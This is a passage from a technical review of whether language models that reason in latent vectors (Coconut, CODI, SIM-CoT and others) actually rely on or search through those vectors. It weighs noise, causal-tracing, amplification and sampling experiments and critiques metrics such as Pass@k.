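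A fairer comparison would corrupt every reasoning position in both kinds of model, leave the markers clean and use vectors of ordinary size. The swaps by Zhang and colleagues and the averaged vectors of Dilgren and Wiegreffe come closer to this, as do some experiments on models that reason about images. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), some replacements for latent tokens were made from random regions of an image, so they resemble what the model normally receives. For each of the four architectures tested, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that answers barely changed even when a single vector replaced every latent token in every problem.

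If even one replacement for the latent vectors leaves accuracy unchanged, the model can do without their original content. A drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model needs that content, because the unfamiliar replacement may itself have caused the drop. The unchanged ProsQA scores under noise are therefore more informative than the large drops, provided that the noise covered all the latent steps.

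### Two routes to one answer

A model that answers correctly without its latent steps may still have been using them. Suppose a model works out "gerpus" twice, once while reading Eva's question and once in its latent steps, and either result is enough to answer correctly. Disabling just one of these calculations would not change the answer, because the other result remains, so each test would suggest that the disabled part was unused. Only disabling both would reveal the redundancy.

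One route may instead be a backup that does nothing until the other fails. Aswal and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary language models in which later layers partly compensate for a deleted one. They therefore treat the use of a latent step as a matter of degree, and ask how strongly the step affects the answer and which directions in its vector are responsible.

### Causal tracing

The transplants by Aswal and colleagues measure influence while the latent steps are present. They adapt causal tracing, a method for locating where a network stores a fact, and take three runs:

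1. The model answers one problem normally (the clean run).
2. It answers a partner problem that has a different answer (the corrupted run).
3. It answers the partner problem again, but with the hidden state at one layer and position replaced by the one from the clean run (the patched run).

The measure of influence is how far the third run moves back towards the first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Aswal and colleagues average it over the tokens of the answer, after skipping fixed phrases such as "The answer is:". For a site $s$, the recovered effect is

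$$\mathrm{IE}(s)=1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}(s)}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where both divergences are from the clean run. A value of 1 means full recovery, zero means none, and a negative value means that the patch made things worse.

Going by the average divergences, patching all question positions recovers about 90% of the effect for Coconut on GPT-2 on ProsQA. Patching all latent steps recovers 7%, which Aswal and colleagues treat as zero. They found small effects when they patched only the output of the attention layers, and count these as evidence for graded use.

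Arithmetic is different. The same calculation gives these recoveries, in per cent:

| Model | GPT-2, question | GPT-2, latent steps | Llama, question | Llama, latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 52 | 69 | 49 | 20 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 50 | 64 | 31 | 14 |
| CODI | 60 | 48 | 55 | 29 |
| Pause-token control | 54 | 43 | 64 | 47 |

For the pause-token control, "latent steps" means its extra positions. The two figures for a model need not add up to 100, because both places can hold the same information. In Coconut on GPT-2, latent steps from the clean problem move the answer most of the way back to that problem's answer, even though the model is given a different question. The first three steps each recover about 40% by themselves, and the sixth recovers only 7%. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that early steps are particularly influential.

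The control feeds no hidden states back, yet its extra positions are also influential. Influence at these positions therefore does not show that a model relies on recurrence. Aswal and colleagues describe the latent steps as the strongest source of influence in CODI too, but in these averages the question has more influence.

Causal tracing makes the question and the latent steps conflict, which does not happen in normal use. It shows which one the answer follows when they conflict, but the model may rely on them differently when they agree.

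### Strengthening the directions that matter

A latent vector could be influential in a few directions and inert in the rest, and a test on the whole vector might then miss the effect. Aswal and colleagues looked for such directions with gradients. For each problem $i$ and latent step $t$, the gradient $g_{i,t}$ of the error with respect to the hidden state points in the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest. They stacked the gradients from all problems into a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions the gradients share, to keep the fewest that capture 95% of their total squared size. With these directions as the columns of $B_t$, they rescaled the part of the hidden state that lies along them:

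$$h_{i,t}\;\leftarrow\;h_{i,t}+(\alpha-1)\,B_tB_t^{\top}h_{i,t}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes that part of the vector, setting it to 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and larger values amplify that part, up to a factor of 100. The control applies the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive directions left Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 at 98.0%. Amplifying them by 100 changed 34.4% of its answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. These 12 or so sensitive directions contain only 2.6% of the vector's length, so the amplified part is about 2.6 times as long as the original vector. Twelve random directions out of 768 contain about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 12.5%, of a vector's length. The random change was therefore about five times larger, so size alone cannot explain why amplifying the sensitive directions changed more answers.

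On Llama, Coconut's answers changed at much smaller amplification factors. Amplifying two directions by a factor of five changed half of the answers, while amplifying random directions changed none. The two directions account for 2.2% of the vector's length, so the added component is less than a tenth as long as the vector. But with CODI on Llama, amplification changed no answers at any factor.

These results do not show that latent steps normally influence ProsQA answers, because deleting the same directions has no effect. Networks often have directions along which a small change alters the output, and gradient search is designed to find them. The changed answers may also be broken. In mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2, amplifying random directions tenfold changed every answer.

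For arithmetic, deletion is the more useful half of the experiment. The table gives accuracy in per cent, next to the results of removing the latent steps altogether:

| Model | Normal use | Steps removed | Sensitive directions deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| GPT-2, mixed-stage | 30.8 | 39.1 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
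| GPT-2, pause-token control | 26.4 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama, Coconut | 33.2 | 12.1 | 31.3 | 33.4 |
| Llama, mixed-stage | 51.7 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama, CODI | 44.6 | 23.5 | 11.3 | 44.6 |
| Llama, pause-token control | 26.8 | 3.9 | 25.6 | 26.9 |

On GPT-2, removing Coconut's latent steps does about as much damage as deleting the sensitive directions. On Llama, removing the steps lowers the score by 21 points, but deleting the directions lowers it by only two. Transplanting latent steps also had little effect on the Llama model, and using averaged vectors lowered the score of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version by 5.8 points. Most of the 21-point drop therefore probably comes from losing the positions rather than the contents of the vectors, much as in Render-of-Thought.

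Aswal and colleagues caution that their interventions can push a model outside the conditions it was trained for, and that the results can fit more than one explanation of the mechanism. They treat influence as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a latent step belongs to the mechanism. Their directions show where a model is sensitive but not what those directions mean, and a linear method may miss curved structure. They also trained a separate model for each task, so some of the contrast between ProsQA and arithmetic may come from training.

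### A model that improves without its latent steps

The mixed-stage row for GPT-2 looks contradictory. Removing the latent steps raises accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, which suggests that they do harm, but deleting a part of them lowers it to 9.9%, which suggests that the model depends on them. With the steps removed, the model solved 184 test problems it had failed before, but failed 74 it had solved.

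The training schedule may explain this. In ordinary Coconut, each training stage replaces the previous one. Cui and colleagues found that after such training, a model given fewer latent steps than usual often answers immediately instead of writing out the remaining steps. The last stages seem to have overwritten what it learned earlier. When they kept examples from earlier stages in the training data, the model went back to writing the missing steps. The mixed-stage model of Aswal and colleagues was trained in a similar way.

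Without latent steps, this model probably switches to written reasoning, since it does nearly as well as a GPT-2 trained to write its steps. The Llama result is consistent with this, at 49.4% without latent steps compared with 53.3% for written reasoning. The two GPT-2 results would then be compatible. The model fails when its latent steps are damaged because it still relies on them, but when they are removed it uses written reasoning, which works better.

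The same switch could explain why removal lowered this model's accuracy on ProsQA from 96.0% to 91.8% even though deleting its sensitive directions made no difference. GPT-2 makes more mistakes on that task when it writes out the chain. Reading the model's output after removal would test both explanations directly.

### When necessity is the right question

Zhang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues mostly ask whether a model relies on its latent steps or bypasses them. A defender of that approach can reply that, in practice, what matters is whether the steps are necessary. If Coconut scores the same on ProsQA with no latent steps, there is no reason to run six extra passes through the network. If the answer would be the same without the latent steps, inspecting them is a poor way to find out what produced it, and blocking one of them will not prevent it. On this view, it doesn't matter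 that a hundredfold amplification can change the answer.

The reply is convincing for decisions about compute but less so for monitoring. The mixed-stage model can do without its latent steps, yet in ordinary operation its answers depend on them, so a monitor that ignored them would miss computation that affects the answers. Influence also matters for tampering, because a small, well-aimed change to a latent vector can alter an answer that the model could have reached without that vector. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* examines when the output commits to an answer separately from when the latent vectors do. Aswal and colleagues describe its results as a gap between an early bias in the output and a later commitment in the vectors. Cutting the latent steps short can reveal the early bias but not the later commitment.

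Greater dependence on latent steps is not evidence of better reasoning. Aswal and colleagues note that stronger supervision could force a model to rely on its latent steps without making them a faithful record of how it reasons. Render-of-Thought is an extreme case. It fails almost completely when its latent steps are removed, but does just as well when a constant replaces them.

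## Whether holding several candidates amounts to search

A hidden state can encode several candidates without the model searching among them. In a search, the model extends the candidates in later steps and uses the results to choose which ones to drop. Hao and colleagues saw signs of search on ProsQA, where pretrained models hardly need their latent steps. Cui and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 trained with Coconut on school arithmetic, where the model does need its latent steps. They counted the different continuations the model wrote after each one.

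### Sampling after a latent prefix

The test requires a model that can stop its latent reasoning partway and write out the rest, so Cui and colleagues used their version of Coconut that keeps examples from earlier stages in the training data. At stage $k$, the share of data from each stage $i$ up to $k$ was proportional to $i+1$. At stage 3, for example, stages 0 to 3 supplied 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. This mixing also raised accuracy with fully latent reasoning from 34.1% to 41.1%.

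For each problem, the model took between one and five latent steps, then wrote the remaining steps and the answer 100 times. It drew each token at temperature 1, which means with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. In the comparison runs, the first steps were written ones, chosen without randomness, and only the rest varied. The table gives the average number of distinct results in 100 samples:

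| Steps fixed | Next step, latent | Next step, written | Final answer, latent | Final answer, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 3.68 | 28.35 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 20.38 | 3.31 | 25.50 | 6.59 |
| 3 | 20.00 | 2.73 | 21.82 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 17.22 | 2.01 | 17.74 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 15.84 | 1.27 | 15.84 | 1.37 |

A latent step clearly leaves more possibilities open than a written one. Cui and colleagues take this as support for Coconut's basic idea that a model can keep more possibilities open if it never has to pick a word. They expected a true breadth-first search to accumulate possibilities with every step, but the number of possible next steps rises only slightly before falling, and the number of possible final answers falls throughout. They conclude that the model prunes candidates before it has explored them properly.

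They also checked whether the extra candidates help. Pass@100 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 100 samples, and the majority vote takes the commonest answer. In per cent:

| Steps fixed | Pass@100, latent | Pass@100, written | Majority vote, latent | Majority vote, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.3 | 62.2 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 55.3 | 41.7 | 44.1 |
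| 3 | 75.7 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 70.4 | 45.9 | 39.7 | 43.5 |
| 5 | 69.1 | 44.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 |

After latent steps, the right answer appears among the model's samples far more often, but it is the most common answer slightly less often. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the capacity to both keep many candidates and single out the correct one. They think latent steps may do little more than compress the written solution, so that the model generates fewer steps without exploring more paths.

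### What a search should do to the counts

A successful search for one answer ends with one answer. In the two-layer construction of Zhu and colleagues, the vector for the example graph holds one node, then three, then five, but the network outputs only G, so nearly all of 100 answers sampled after the last step would be G. The fall from 28.35 to 15.84 final answers is therefore what a search would produce as it ruled out candidates, although a good search would have got much closer to one.

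The number of next steps is a better measure of growth, but even that number should be expected to grow only if the search never discards an option. Hao and colleagues made a weaker claim, since their model already narrows its options at the second latent step.

Arithmetic also has no graph for the model to explore. In the crossword problem, a solver can start with 10×3=30 or 5×8=40, and the count includes both as candidates, but the solution requires both steps. A model that held both would therefore not be weighing rival paths, and dropping the first after computing it would not be pruning.

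The count also measures different things as the number of latent steps grows. After five latent steps, the figures for the next step and the final answer are identical, including the median and the extremes, presumably because only the answer is left to write. After four, they are nearly identical. The early rows therefore count mostly equations and the late rows mostly single numbers. An equation can vary in its operands, operation and result, so this switch alone could explain some of the decline from 20.38 to 15.84.

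The model also makes fewer random choices when it takes more latent steps. After one latent step on the grass problem, it still has to sample several equations before it reaches 300, and an error in any of them can change the answer. After five steps, it samples only the answer. Fewer random choices would produce fewer distinct answers and a lower Pass@100 even if the latent vectors discarded nothing. Pass@100 also falls in the written runs, by 18 points between one fixed step and five, compared with 13 points in the latent runs.

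The majority vote gives the pruning claim better support. If the model dropped candidates because it had found them to be wrong, the correct answer should win more often as fewer candidates remain. Instead, majority-vote accuracy falls from 44.2% to 39.4% as latent steps replace written ones, while with written prefixes it stays almost level. The model may be dropping correct candidates too early, or its arithmetic may be getting less accurate, with no candidates involved. Distinguishing these explanations would require following individual candidates from one latent step to the next, which is not possible with totals.

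### Spread, uncertainty and Pass@100

Many distinct samples can come from a model that has one favourite answer and is unsure of it. Suppose a model gives its favourite a probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over 40 near misses, at 1% each. In 100 samples, the expected number of distinct answers is

$$1 + 40\,(1-0.99^{100}) \approx 26$$

which is about what Cui and colleagues found after two latent steps. Nobody would say that this model was exploring 26 paths. The extremes in their data also look more like noise than exploration. On one problem, 100 samples after three latent steps produced 97 different next steps, and no school arithmetic problem has 97 sensible ways to continue.

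Uncertainty and superposition are hard to separate here because sampling only reveals the output distribution. A model might spread its probability because its vector encodes several worked-out alternatives, or because the vector encodes one calculation imprecisely. It would help to check which sampled steps belong to some valid solution. Many should if the vector holds real candidates, whereas an imprecise calculation should produce near misses such as 2/0.5=5.

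Pass@100 has a similar weakness, because a little probability in the right place goes a long way. If a model gives the correct answer with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $k=100$, a correct answer with a probability of 1% on each try has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 2% has an 87% chance. A model that gave the correct answer to every question a probability of 2% and some wrong answer 30% would score about 87% on Pass@100 and zero on the majority vote. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, notes that accuracy on a single try and success over many tries can move in opposite directions, so it plots the whole curve from 1 to 256 tries.

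How much of this is luck depends on how many answers are plausible. *INFUSER* (2026) keeps open-answer mathematics problems in its Pass@k comparison but leaves out pure multiple-choice tests, since a model can cover a handful of options by guessing. By that standard, Cui and colleagues were right to use arithmetic. ProsQA questions have only two options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

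Numeric answers do not remove the problem entirely, however. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model on probability questions whose test set contained only 30 possible answers. With 8,192 tries per question, the model answered every question correctly at least once. School arithmetic has more possible answers, but many of them are small whole numbers. If the answer were equally likely to be any of 100 numbers, a model guessing among them at random would have a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 100 tries.

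Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the samples are correct. They prove that Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

$$\text{Pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

For $k=100$, 63% of the weight lies on thresholds below 1%, and more than 99% lies below 5%. Pass@100 therefore mostly counts the problems that the model has at least a small chance of answering correctly. In one of their experiments, a model that had led at large $k$ fell back sharply once they required 2.5% of its samples to be correct.

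For Coconut after five latent steps, Pass@100 exceeds the majority vote by about 30 points. On the problems that account for this gap, the correct answer appeared among the samples but did not win the vote. If it typically appeared in 20 of the 100 samples, the model was holding a serious candidate, but if it appeared only once, it may have appeared by chance. Cover@τ would distinguish these cases. One could also raise the temperature of the written runs until they too produced about 16 distinct answers, then compare Pass@100 again.

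The 25-point gap also comes from a narrow comparison. Cui and colleagues fixed the first written step so that they could compare one latent prefix with one written prefix, whereas 100 ordinary written samples would include different first steps. Their result shows that a latent step commits the model less than a single fixed sentence does, but not that latent reasoning finds more correct answers than written reasoning over 100 attempts with no fixed first step.

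### The same pattern without feedback

The evidence for search on ProsQA is that probability spreads over several categories after early latent steps, then concentrates on the correct one. Aswal and colleagues asked whether a model must feed hidden states back to show this pattern. They repeated Hao and colleagues' probe over the test set. After a given number of latent steps, they began the next sentence with "Every" and measured the probability of each category at the matching distance from the start.

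The table gives results for GPT-2. Spread is the entropy over the candidates divided by its maximum, so 1 means an even split and 0 means one candidate has all the probability. The other columns give the percentage of problems on which the leading candidate lay on a path to the answer. These columns omit longer prefixes because few ProsQA graphs are deep enough.

| Latent steps | Spread, Coconut | Spread, pause-token control | Spread, mixed-stage Coconut | Correct, Coconut | Correct, pause-token control | Correct, mixed-stage Coconut |
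|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 |

The pause-token control has no feedback loop, yet it narrows its candidates just as Coconut does and ends up slightly more accurate. Mixed-stage Coconut keeps the loop and changes only the training schedule, but it reverses the pattern, starting out nearly always right and getting worse with more latent steps. The schedule therefore affects this pattern more than the recurrence does, at least in GPT-2. In Llama, the control again matched Coconut, but the mixed-stage model did not show the reversal, and its leading candidate was correct in 85% to 91% of problems at every step.

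After one latent step, the candidates had a combined absolute probability of 0.00 (to two decimals) in both Coconut and the control, compared with 0.97 in mixed-stage Coconut. The first two models therefore assigned almost no probability to any of these categories as the next word, and the spread in the table shows how that tiny amount was divided among them. Forgetting would explain this, since the model is trained to continue after one latent step long before it is trained to continue after four. Mixed-stage training keeps including the early continuations, and the resulting model names the right category after one step. If forgetting is the cause, the rising confidence in Coconut partly reflects what the model was last trained on, and the probe would show this rise whether or not the model searches.

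The experiment shows that the pattern is not enough to infer that Coconut carries a search from one latent step to the next. Coconut might still search in another way. The control has the same twelve layers and the same number of extra positions, and both models might use these to explore the graph without feedback.

On arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues tested for superposition directly by counting the positions where vocabulary projection finds two or more different intermediate results. For GPT-2, the share of such positions was 10.7% with Coconut, 12.6% with CODI and 23.1% with the pause-token control. Even these results may not be rival candidates. In the crossword problem, for example, 30 and 40 are both correct, and the solution needs both. The many distinct samples that Cui and colleagues obtained on the same kind of problem therefore have no clear counterpart in the intermediate results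 that projection finds in the vectors.

### Feeding a model a mixture of words

Superposition is easiest to study when the experimenter puts it there. Soft Thinking is a method that does this without any training. An ordinary language model computes its probabilities for the next word, but instead of picking one, it receives the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

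$$\tilde e_t=\sum_k p_{t,k}\,e_k$$

This input would let the model reason along several lines at once, if it is able to. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers. Every 50 steps, they ran the model twice from the same point, once with the mixture and once with only its most probable word, and compared what each layer would predict. The model treated the mixture almost exactly like its most probable word. In the middle layers, the two predictions differed by a KL divergence of about $10^{-4}$, and the hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

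One reason is that the weights were barely mixed to begin with. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, which corresponds to a blend of two words at roughly 95% and 5%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also tried equal blends of 3, 10 and 15 words, and these collapsed in the middle layers too. They add that the blended words were often punctuation marks or prepositions. A blend of two kinds of bracket is not evidence that the model is considering two ways to solve a problem.

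Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, reached the same conclusion on QwQ-32B with a different method. Over nearly a million steps, they compared the model's next prediction after the full mixture with its predictions after the first and the second word alone. The mixture's prediction was almost the same as the first word's and usually completely different from the second's. They then blended two words with different meanings at 60% and 40% and followed both through the layers. Continuations of both words became more likely in the first two or three layers, but after that the first word's continuations dominated and the second's faded.

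So the model briefly represents both readings, then prunes one within a single pass, before exploring either any further. The result is close to always choosing the most probable word. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking scored 80.1% on QwQ-32B, compared with 82.4% for ordinary sampling, and it also trailed sampling on two other models of that size. Wu and colleagues improved it by adding random noise to the weights so that different runs favour different words, which restores exploration across runs but not within a single vector.

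These models were never trained on blended inputs, so their failure to use one is only weak evidence about models that train on their own hidden states. It does show that a model given a superposition as input does not necessarily compute in superposition.

### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Coconut models do train on their own hidden states, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the starting point matters. In pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on ProsQA, the final answer was the leading category from the first latent step onwards. On PrOntoQA, the model assigned about 93% probability to the correct answer, "True" or "False", before the latent steps began. That probability dropped to around 60% during the latent steps and recovered afterwards, so the steps seem to have interrupted an answer that was already there.

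There may be exceptions. On 17 of 500 ProsQA test problems, the model was right with its latent steps and wrong without them. On those problems the final answer held only 25% to 35% of the probability, and most of the rest lay on categories unconnected to the current step. That is uncertainty, but not the kind a search produces, which would favour neighbours of the nodes already reached. (An earlier version of the work, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, gives the accuracy without latent steps as 96.6%.)

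Small models trained from scratch, by contrast, keep the wrong neighbours as candidates alongside the correct next node, and the two-layer model fails on most problems without its latent steps.

The contrast is less sharp in deeper models. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained three models at each depth, with 768 dimensions throughout, the average accuracies in per cent were:

| Layers | With latent steps | Without latent steps |
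|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 |

The twelve-layer model that fell from 91.2% to 34.1% was atypical. The average drop at eight and twelve layers is only 15 to 17 points, and at twelve layers it varies widely between runs. The probe results are consistent with this: at two and four layers, probability moves along the path step by step, while at eight and twelve the final answer appears early. Depth seems to encourage the bypass shortcut, even without pretraining. But the shortcut can't fully explain the small drop, because the deeper models also learned the task less well. At twelve layers, accuracy without latent steps is close to guessing, so those models had not just found the answer in one pass.

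This fits the theory better than a uniform result would. The construction by Zhu and colleagues uses latent steps to make up for a lack of layers, and they cite a proof that a transformer can solve reachability without latent steps if its depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. For 23 nodes, the base-2 logarithm is about 4.5. The proof does not show that five layers are enough, but a model with eight or more is less likely to need to spread a search over several latent steps.

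### Width and pretraining

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that whether superposition appears in models trained from scratch depends on embedding width, the number of dimensions in each vector. Width limits how many nodes a vector can hold without blurring them together, and extra layers add computation without raising that limit. They give a different explanation for why pretrained models lack superposition.

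The construction by Zhu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how wide the vectors must be. It divides each vector into three compartments for node information, each at least as wide as the vocabulary, plus some space for position. The small models have a vocabulary of 40 symbols, so they would need at least 120 dimensions. Two-layer models scored 67.1% with 128 dimensions, 75.4% with 256, 91.6% with 384 and 96.7% with 768. Four-layer models improved at almost the same widths. Trained models evidently need two or three times as many dimensions as the construction, but the estimate has the right order of magnitude. Models that were too narrow also scored about the same with and without latent steps, but this was because they failed at the task, not because they took a shortcut.

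Their other test of width is less convincing than the comparison at a fixed depth, because it changed depth as well. They held the number of parameters at about 15 million and made the models deeper and narrower, and accuracy fell from 96.0% with 2 layers and 768 dimensions to 72.4% with 12 layers and 320 dimensions. They attribute the fall to narrower width, but 12-layer models with 768 dimensions averaged 71.7%, and 8-layer models did about equally well with 384 dimensions and with 768. Most of the fall therefore comes from the added depth.

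Width cannot explain why pretrained GPT-2 lacks superposition, since it has 768 dimensions too. Its vocabulary is far larger, but a single ProsQA problem involves only about 23 categories. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the lack of superposition in pretrained models to next-word prediction, which rewards a model for settling on one word by its last layer. Coconut feeds the last layer's output back in as the next input, so whatever the model discards there is missing from the next latent step.

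They tested this on Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They fed it equal blends of random words and measured how evenly it spread its predictions. At the start of training, the last layer spread its predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary. The predictions then became steadily more concentrated, however many words were in the blend. In GPT-2, the last layer's predictions remained concentrated after Coconut fine-tuning.

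The experiment shows that pretrained models make confident predictions from blended inputs, but it is weak evidence that pretraining destroys superposition. A network with random weights makes nearly even predictions from any input, including a single word, so the high starting value does not mean that the network was keeping the blended words apart. Comparing blends with single words at every checkpoint would be more informative. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained one set of small models to write out the steps, which is next-word prediction, before applying Coconut. These models still showed superposition, with somewhat more weight on the correct node, so next-word training cannot be the only cause of its loss, as the researchers accept.

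The training targets may matter as much, because the small models are trained only to predict the next node. A model that has not yet determined which branch leads to the goal minimizes its loss by splitting its probability among the branches. This alone could produce the pattern of a leading node and its wrong neighbours.

For the same reason, even the small models have not quite been shown to search. Zhu and colleagues found that the second layer of such a model attends mainly to links from nodes it has already reached, as it would if it were extending several branches at once. Removing one wrong neighbour from a latent vector would test this directly. If the model is searching, that node's children should disappear from the next vector while the other branches continue. If the neighbour only reflects uncertainty, removing it should change little.

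## Whether stronger supervision trades shortcuts for diversity

Cui and colleagues conclude from their shortcut and sampling tests that stronger supervision reduces both shortcuts and diversity. Strong supervision ties each latent step to something written, which makes it harder for the model to answer without its latent steps. They argue that the same constraint leaves each step less room to hold alternatives, so the model keeps fewer candidates. Weak supervision has the opposite effects. If they are right, a designer who wants latent steps to matter to the answer has to accept that they will explore less.

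Their main evidence is a comparison of four methods on school arithmetic. In the table below, "accuracy kept" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model keeps after they add large random noise to its latent reasoning. "Distinct answers" is the average number of different final answers in 100 samples after fully latent reasoning.

| Method | Supervision | Accuracy kept, Llama | Accuracy kept, GPT-2 | Distinct answers, Llama | Distinct answers, GPT-2 |
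|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 56% | 11% | 10.0 | 15.84 |
| CODI | weak | 49% | 20% | 6.39 | 12.96 |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 18% | 17% | 7.46 | 13.57 |
| CoLaR | strong | 13% | 15% | 7.63 | 3.21 |

On Llama, the two weakly supervised methods keep about half their accuracy under noise, while the two strongly supervised ones keep less than a fifth. On GPT-2, Coconut produces about five times as many distinct answers as CoLaR. These results are the strongest support for the claim, but the shortcut result and the diversity result come from different models.

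### The same comparison on the other model

On GPT-2, the models keep 11% to 20% of their accuracy under noise, and this share no longer follows supervision strength. Coconut keeps the least and CODI the most, though both have weak supervision.

The gap on Llama is real but hard to interpret, because the share of accuracy a model loses depends on its starting accuracy. Under noise, CODI falls 28 points, from 55.6% to 27.5%, while CoLaR falls 22 points, from 25.2% to 3.3%, which is a smaller drop but a larger share. Wei and colleagues got 28.8% from a Llama model trained to answer immediately, so neither CODI nor Coconut (20.6% under noise) beats a model without latent steps when its own are corrupted. SIM-CoT drops to 10.1%, far below that baseline. Noise therefore removes more than the benefit of its latent steps, and some of its apparent dependence on them may be fragility.

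The evidence for a bypass is strongest on ProsQA, where SIM-CoT's step loss hardly helps. On Llama, SIM-CoT still answers 97.6% of the problems correctly under noise. Only CoLaR falls to near the level of guessing, so the contrast on this task is between CoLaR and the other methods, not between strong and weak supervision.

The diversity results also change with the model. On Llama, both strongly supervised methods produce more distinct answers than CODI, and CoLaR comes second overall. Cui and colleagues note that CODI does not fit the trade-off, and suggest that this is because its shortcut signals are stronger than those of SIM-CoT and CoLaR, so the model maps the question directly to an answer and has little to explore.

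It is plausible that shortcuts themselves reduce diversity, but this would undermine the claim that weak supervision brings both. Weak supervision would then increase the number of candidates by leaving the model more freedom and decrease it by encouraging shortcuts, and nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the shortcut without the diversity in a pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA, which showed little sign of superposition.

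### What else differs between the methods

The Coconut row of the table combines results from two versions of the model. Cui and colleagues ran the noise test on the original Coconut and counted distinct answers from their improved version, which keeps examples from earlier stages in the training data. They did not publish both measurements on arithmetic for either version.

There is also a slip in the accuracy they list next to the diversity counts. For improved Coconut on GPT-2 they list 34.09%, which is the original Coconut's score, while their text gives 41.06%. The majority vote over 100 samples is right on 39.42% of problems. Voting would therefore raise accuracy by about five points if 34.09% were correct, but lower it by almost two if 41.06% is.

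The diversity argument depends mostly on CoLaR's 3.21 distinct answers on GPT-2, which seem to reflect poor training more than careful selection. The median is 1, so all 100 samples agreed on at least half of the problems. But the most common answer was right on only 18.4% of problems, so on at least 31%, all 100 samples gave the same wrong answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also had trouble with CoLaR on GPT-2. They used a milder compression of two tokens per latent step and got 11.1% accuracy, compared with 42.2% on Llama.

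Compression strongly affects accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested one trained Llama model at two compression levels, so the weights and the supervision were the same in both tests. The model scored 40.1% at a compression of two, with about 13 latent steps per problem, and 26.8% at a compression of five, with fewer than six. Other design choices also change accuracy by several points. When Tan and colleagues replaced their scaled sum of embeddings with a plain average, accuracy at a compression of five fell from 26.8% to 20.6%.

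Unlike the other methods, CoLaR also draws its latent vectors at random. Cui and colleagues describe sampling the final answer 100 times but don't mention drawing new latent vectors for each sample. If they kept the vectors fixed, their count leaves out the variety that CoLaR's random head is designed to produce.

Training schedules also differ. Cui and colleagues list 25 passes through the arithmetic data for Coconut, 20 for CODI and 40 for SIM-CoT. For every method except Coconut, they used the developers' published arithmetic models where they could. The comparison still has some value, but it covers only four methods, and any of these differences could explain their ranking.

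### Adding supervision to a single method

A better test is to take one method and strengthen its supervision. Cui and colleagues' results allow nearly this comparison, because their SIM-CoT is CODI with the step loss added. The two are almost equally accurate, so differences in accuracy should not distort the counts much.

On Llama, adding the step loss cuts the share of accuracy kept under noise from 49% to 18% and raises the number of distinct answers from 6.39 to 7.46. On GPT-2, the share falls from 20% to 17% and the number of distinct answers rises from 12.96 to 13.57. In both models, stronger supervision comes with less apparent shortcut behaviour and slightly more diversity. The increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the predicted decrease.

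In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) changed the supervision within Coconut and tested for shortcuts differently, by editing ProsQA problems so that the correct answer switched to the other option. For example, changing "Every terpus is a gerpus" to "Every terpus is a boompus" in Eva's problem would make Eva a boompus. A search program checked that each edit switched the correct answer, and 405 of the 500 test problems allowed such an edit. They then measured the share of originally correct answers that switched to the new correct answer after the edit.

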